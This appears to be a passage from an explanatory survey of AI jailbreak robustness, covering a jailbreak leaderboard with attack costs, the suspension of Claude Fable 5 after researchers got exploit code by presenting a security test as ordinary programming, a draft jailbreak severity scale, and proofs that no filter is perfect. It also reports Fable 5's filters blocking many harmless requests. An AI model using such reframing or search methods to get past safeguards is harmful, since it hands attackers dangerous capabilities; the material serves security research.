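On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one of the five domains, although the expert had not tailored them to any model. Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok in cybersecurity alone cost $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary. Someone blocked by one company's filters can switch to a model with weaker ones, so strong filters at two companies protect the public less than they protect those companies' own products.

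The previous Claude and GPT models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert attacks that worked in biology fell from ten to zero, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound because the search never succeeded. Zero successes in 1,000 random trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, so a pool of 100 million combinations could contain up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The dollar figures also assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit and picks combinations at random.

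The leaderboard doesn't test token-optimisation attacks. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that search against a live target, including GCG and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running a separate search for each case would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore show resistance to well-known techniques in fixed combinations, which is what most casual attackers would use.

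Franco reached a more pessimistic conclusion about Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in June 2026, describing even the most-tested models as "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". The two results are compatible because the tests differed. Franco's attacks could adapt to each request, targeted the models without their product filters, and succeeded on a small share of requests. The leaderboard required one fixed attack to work on 75% of a domain, against whatever protection the company had put in place.

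In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan released a newer comparison, which also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters meant to block use of its unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Testers had spent thousands of hours on these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

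The cause was a report from researchers at Amazon. Without using an optimised string, they had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Techzine, they presented a security test as ordinary programming work.

Changing the stated purpose of a request resembles persuasion, in that it makes the same work look acceptable. This is also hard to filter, because a programmer has to find a program's flaws before repairing them. A filter that blocked every request to find flaws would make the model useless for one of its main tasks.

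Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its order on June 30, and users regained access the next day.

The 99% figure applies to a technique that the new filter was trained to catch, so it's weak evidence of how well the filter will handle the next rewording. The filter also flags more harmless requests during everyday coding. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 an unusually wide safety margin, setting its filters to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8 instead, which makes a mistaken block less disruptive for the user.

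Even after this repair, Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks, many minor and some harmful. It considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to them.

### Rating a jailbreak's severity

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much the Amazon bypass mattered, and they had no common scale for judging this. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after the launch, Anthropic had also disputed a hacker's claim to have jailbroken the model.

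In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

| Part of the rating | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools |
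| Severity | Capability scope | How many different kinds of attack it helps with |
| Likelihood | Ease of deployment | How easily someone can put it to use |
| Likelihood | Ease of discovery | How easily someone can find or obtain it |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

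Anthropic had published a similar draft after the Fable 5 episode, including an example of how the baseline changes over time. A jailbreak that made a model find the software flaw Log4Shell in 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects that flaw. By this reasoning, the Amazon bypass would also score zero for capability gain, provided that Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was fair. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, so it would be better if someone else set the baseline.

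An optimised string and a simple rewording would get high scores for different reasons. A universal string works on many kinds of task and is easy to use once someone has it, but finding it takes a long search. A rewording may occur to anyone but often unlocks only one kind of task. If someone published the string, its score for ease of discovery would jump from the bottom of the scale to the top, so the rating for an optimised attack is stable only while the string stays secret.

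### Vassilev's proof and the question of cost

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every jailbreak. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. The argument later appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy*.

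The proof uses a hypothetical checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. Let *x* be a prompt the policy forbids, and let *T* be the statement "every program that prints *x* is longer than *n* bits".

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a harmful prompt longer by adding harmless words.
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. *T* is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
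3. Now write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of *T* for some *x*, and then prints that *x*.
4. This program is short. It has a fixed part, plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. If *n* is a million, that is about 20 bits.
5. If the program ever finished, it would have printed *x* with far fewer than *n* bits, which contradicts *T*. It therefore never finishes, and the checker never verifies *T* for any prompt, even though *T* is often true.

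Vassilev concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompt will evade it, but this last step is weaker than the rest of the argument. The checker can't verify a certain statement about the length of computer programs, but a filter can block a prompt without verifying that statement. For example, a filter that blocks every message can't verify the statement either, yet no prompt gets past it. The conclusion needs a further assumption, such as that the filter must also let harmless messages through and that no program can always tell them from adversarial ones.

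Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every possible text, a filter can block all forbidden outputs and pass all permitted ones only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, a filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

Real systems limit the length of their inputs and outputs, so only finitely many texts are possible. Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for this case. Amer and colleagues point out, however, that a perfect output filter then exists in principle, since a program could contain a list of every forbidden text, though the list would be far too long to build. They also cite a result that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an efficient filter may not exist even where a perfect one does.

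Neither proof establishes how often a filter will fail. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden with an arbitrarily low error rate on permitted texts, although no general method exists for finding it. Attackers don't follow a fixed pattern, so a low average error rate can hide a serious weakness. If one message in a million comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, the filter fails on only one message in two million.

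The proofs also don't establish how much effort an attack takes. Vassilev's argument gives attackers no method for finding a prompt, and a prompt that got past the old rules may fail against new ones. Vassilev therefore recommends constant testing and updating so that "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that every system tested had eventually been jailbroken, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. More capable models were hardly any more resistant, and Davies attributed the gains to companies' work on their safeguards.
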